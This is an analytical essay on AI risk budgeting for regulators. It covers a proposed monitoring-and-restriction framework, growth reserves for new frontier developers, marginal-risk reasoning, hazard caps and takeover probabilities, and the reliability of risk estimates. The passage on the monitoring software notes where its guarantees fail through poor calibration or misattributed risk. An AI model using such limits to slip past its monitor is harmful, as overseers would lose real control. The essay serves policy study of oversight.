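A budget can leave out growth even when it covers a single AI system. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that would watch a deployed system, estimate its risk continuously and restrict it when necessary. The risk budget B is the sum of the limits for the training data, the hardware and the models:

B = B(data) + B(hardware) + B(models)

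The equation has no term for a reserve. Banerjee and Raju allow for more components, such as outside tools or interactions with other AI systems, but their budget sets nothing aside for them. Suppose a company divides 10 units of risk into 4 for data, 1 for hardware and 5 for models. If it then connects the system to outside tools that add 2 units, it has to cut an existing share or raise the total. A growth reserve of 2 units would have required stricter limits at the start but left room for the tools.

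The framework does account for uncertainty, because the software aims to keep every component within its limit for a stated number of future steps with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. This resembles setting a river's margin from a chosen level of confidence. Since the allowance for uncertainty is set through the probability, a reader who saw only the three limits could not tell how large it was.

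That probability is only as reliable as the software's estimates of each component's risk. The software cannot observe these risks directly, so it infers them from how the system behaves. The formal guarantees hold only if the estimates are well calibrated and the permitted interventions are strong enough. Banerjee and Raju also accept that behaviour alone may not show which component is responsible. When two components are dangerous only in combination, the method has to assign that risk to one or the other. An error here could move risk from one account to another without changing the total, much as phosphorus from septic tanks can be counted as farm runoff.

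The software may record a guess about the cause of an incident, but the guess stays provisional until later evidence supports it. Without this rule, the software could learn from wrong guesses as if they were facts. The same rule would suit a regulator, which could require supporting evidence before it used part of an uncertainty margin to correct an estimate.

### Whether to leave room for newcomers

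A company that wants part of the pool can argue that the industry is already dangerous and that one more developer hardly matters. David Krueger, an AI researcher, attacks this reasoning in a forum post, *marginal risk is bs*. He points out that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1 percent in a month, the total increase is 10 percent. A developer can also pass a marginal-risk test by dividing the same progress into smaller steps.

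Krueger also reasons that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. He concedes in a footnote that this naive calculation overstates the marginal risk in at least two ways. Dividing the total evenly can mislead because a second catastrophe adds little if the first has already happened. In the table of company numbers above, the fourth company adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeover, and the fifth adds only about 8.

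This correction gives newcomers an advantage. A company with a hazard of 1 percent a month for 18 months creates about a 17 percent chance of catastrophe if it is alone. If other companies already create a 75 percent chance, it raises the total only to 79 percent. Its contribution seems smaller because the others are more dangerous, but in both cases it uses 0.18 of cumulative hazard from the budget. To treat applicants consistently, a regulator should therefore measure their use of the budget in hazard, not in percentage points of extra risk.

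A second objection is that a growth reserve would encourage new companies to enter. Once the regulator has published that there is room for two more, investors may see it as an invitation, and the regulator will find it harder to refuse an applicant who meets the conditions. This objection is stronger for AI than for a river, because people are safer while the reserve is unused. The regulator could set the reserve for new companies at zero and explain why, as Oregon allows its water planners to do. New companies would then have to wait for an existing one to leave, or pay one to reduce its hazard. Paying for a reduction would work only if assessors could confirm that it was real.

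A growth reserve of zero would protect three companies from competition for reasons unrelated to how safe they are, and it would not stop all growth. A developer might reach the frontier before the regulator noticed, or work in a country outside the rules. Like farm runoff, such growth will use up the uncertainty margin if the budget has no room for it. A reasonable compromise would be to reserve room for growth that the regulator expects and cannot refuse, and little or none for companies that need its permission.

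A regulator might also avoid a growth reserve by recalculating the cap whenever a company enters. With a twofold margin, the cap for three companies is 0.47 percent a month, which would fall to 0.35 percent when a fourth entered and 0.28 percent when a fifth did. This method preserves the full margin and reserves nothing for companies that may never enter. It also works partway through the period. If two companies join after nine months, the unused half of the assigned hazard gives all five a cap of 0.28 percent a month for the remaining time.

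For AI, this is the best alternative to a growth reserve as long as the existing companies can reduce their hazard quickly, but they might not be able to. Gan's model separates *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model, from *state hazard*, the danger of operating the current one. A company can stop its step hazard by pausing development, but its state hazard continues during the pause. If a newcomer's arrival pushed the cap below an existing company's state hazard, that company would have to withdraw or restrict its model, or break the rule while it waited for better safety methods.

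The regulator could avoid this by admitting a newcomer only after the existing companies had met the lower cap. Those companies would then have a reason to delay, because missing the cap could keep a competitor out. A firm deadline would help, but the regulator would have to decide what to do if the companies missed it.

A model can also include recalculation as an assumption. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan sets each company's hazard at the national total divided by the number of companies (three in the baseline). This is convenient for studying a race among a fixed number of companies. But if someone used the formula to predict the effect of a fourth company, the total would stay the same by assumption, and the existing companies would appear safer even though they had changed nothing.

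### Whether the estimates are good enough

The most basic objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well enough to budget them. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) wrote that estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable, and warned that a limit on estimated risk could give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They advised companies to define how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds.

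In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that a poor understanding of AI risks is a reason to publish numerical estimates of them. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They reviewed five company safety frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that no company had stated in its framework how much risk it would accept after taking precautions. They want developers to estimate the total risk, including dangers nobody has thought of, even if the figure is a guess. A poorly understood risk should then appear in the assessment with a wide uncertainty range, and others could criticise the guess.

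The two positions are closer than they seem. Collman and colleagues want numbers that people can argue about, and Koessler and colleagues want companies to define risk limits without following them mechanically. Enforcing a cap of 0.28 percent a month would require more precision than either group claims is possible. The assessors could hardly distinguish 0.28 percent from 0.47 percent, and that difference determines whether the budget has room for two more companies.

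A regulator could still use the budget to choose capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. It would estimate how capable a model can be, with given safeguards, before the company exceeds its share. If the regulator planned for five companies instead of three, each share would be smaller, and companies would need stronger safeguards at a lower level of capability. The regulator could record how much of that change was for newcomers and how much for errors in the tests. If the newcomers never came, it could relax only the part meant for them.

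The effect of using one pool for two purposes does not depend on the total being right. Gan's companion paper also considers a case in which regulation reduces the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 25 percent to 10. The total hazard is about 0.105 instead of 0.51. Three companies would have a cap of about 0.2 percent a month, or 0.1 percent with half the budget held back. All the caps are about a fifth of what they were, but if two newcomers use the pool, the largest error it can cover still falls from twofold to 1.2-fold.
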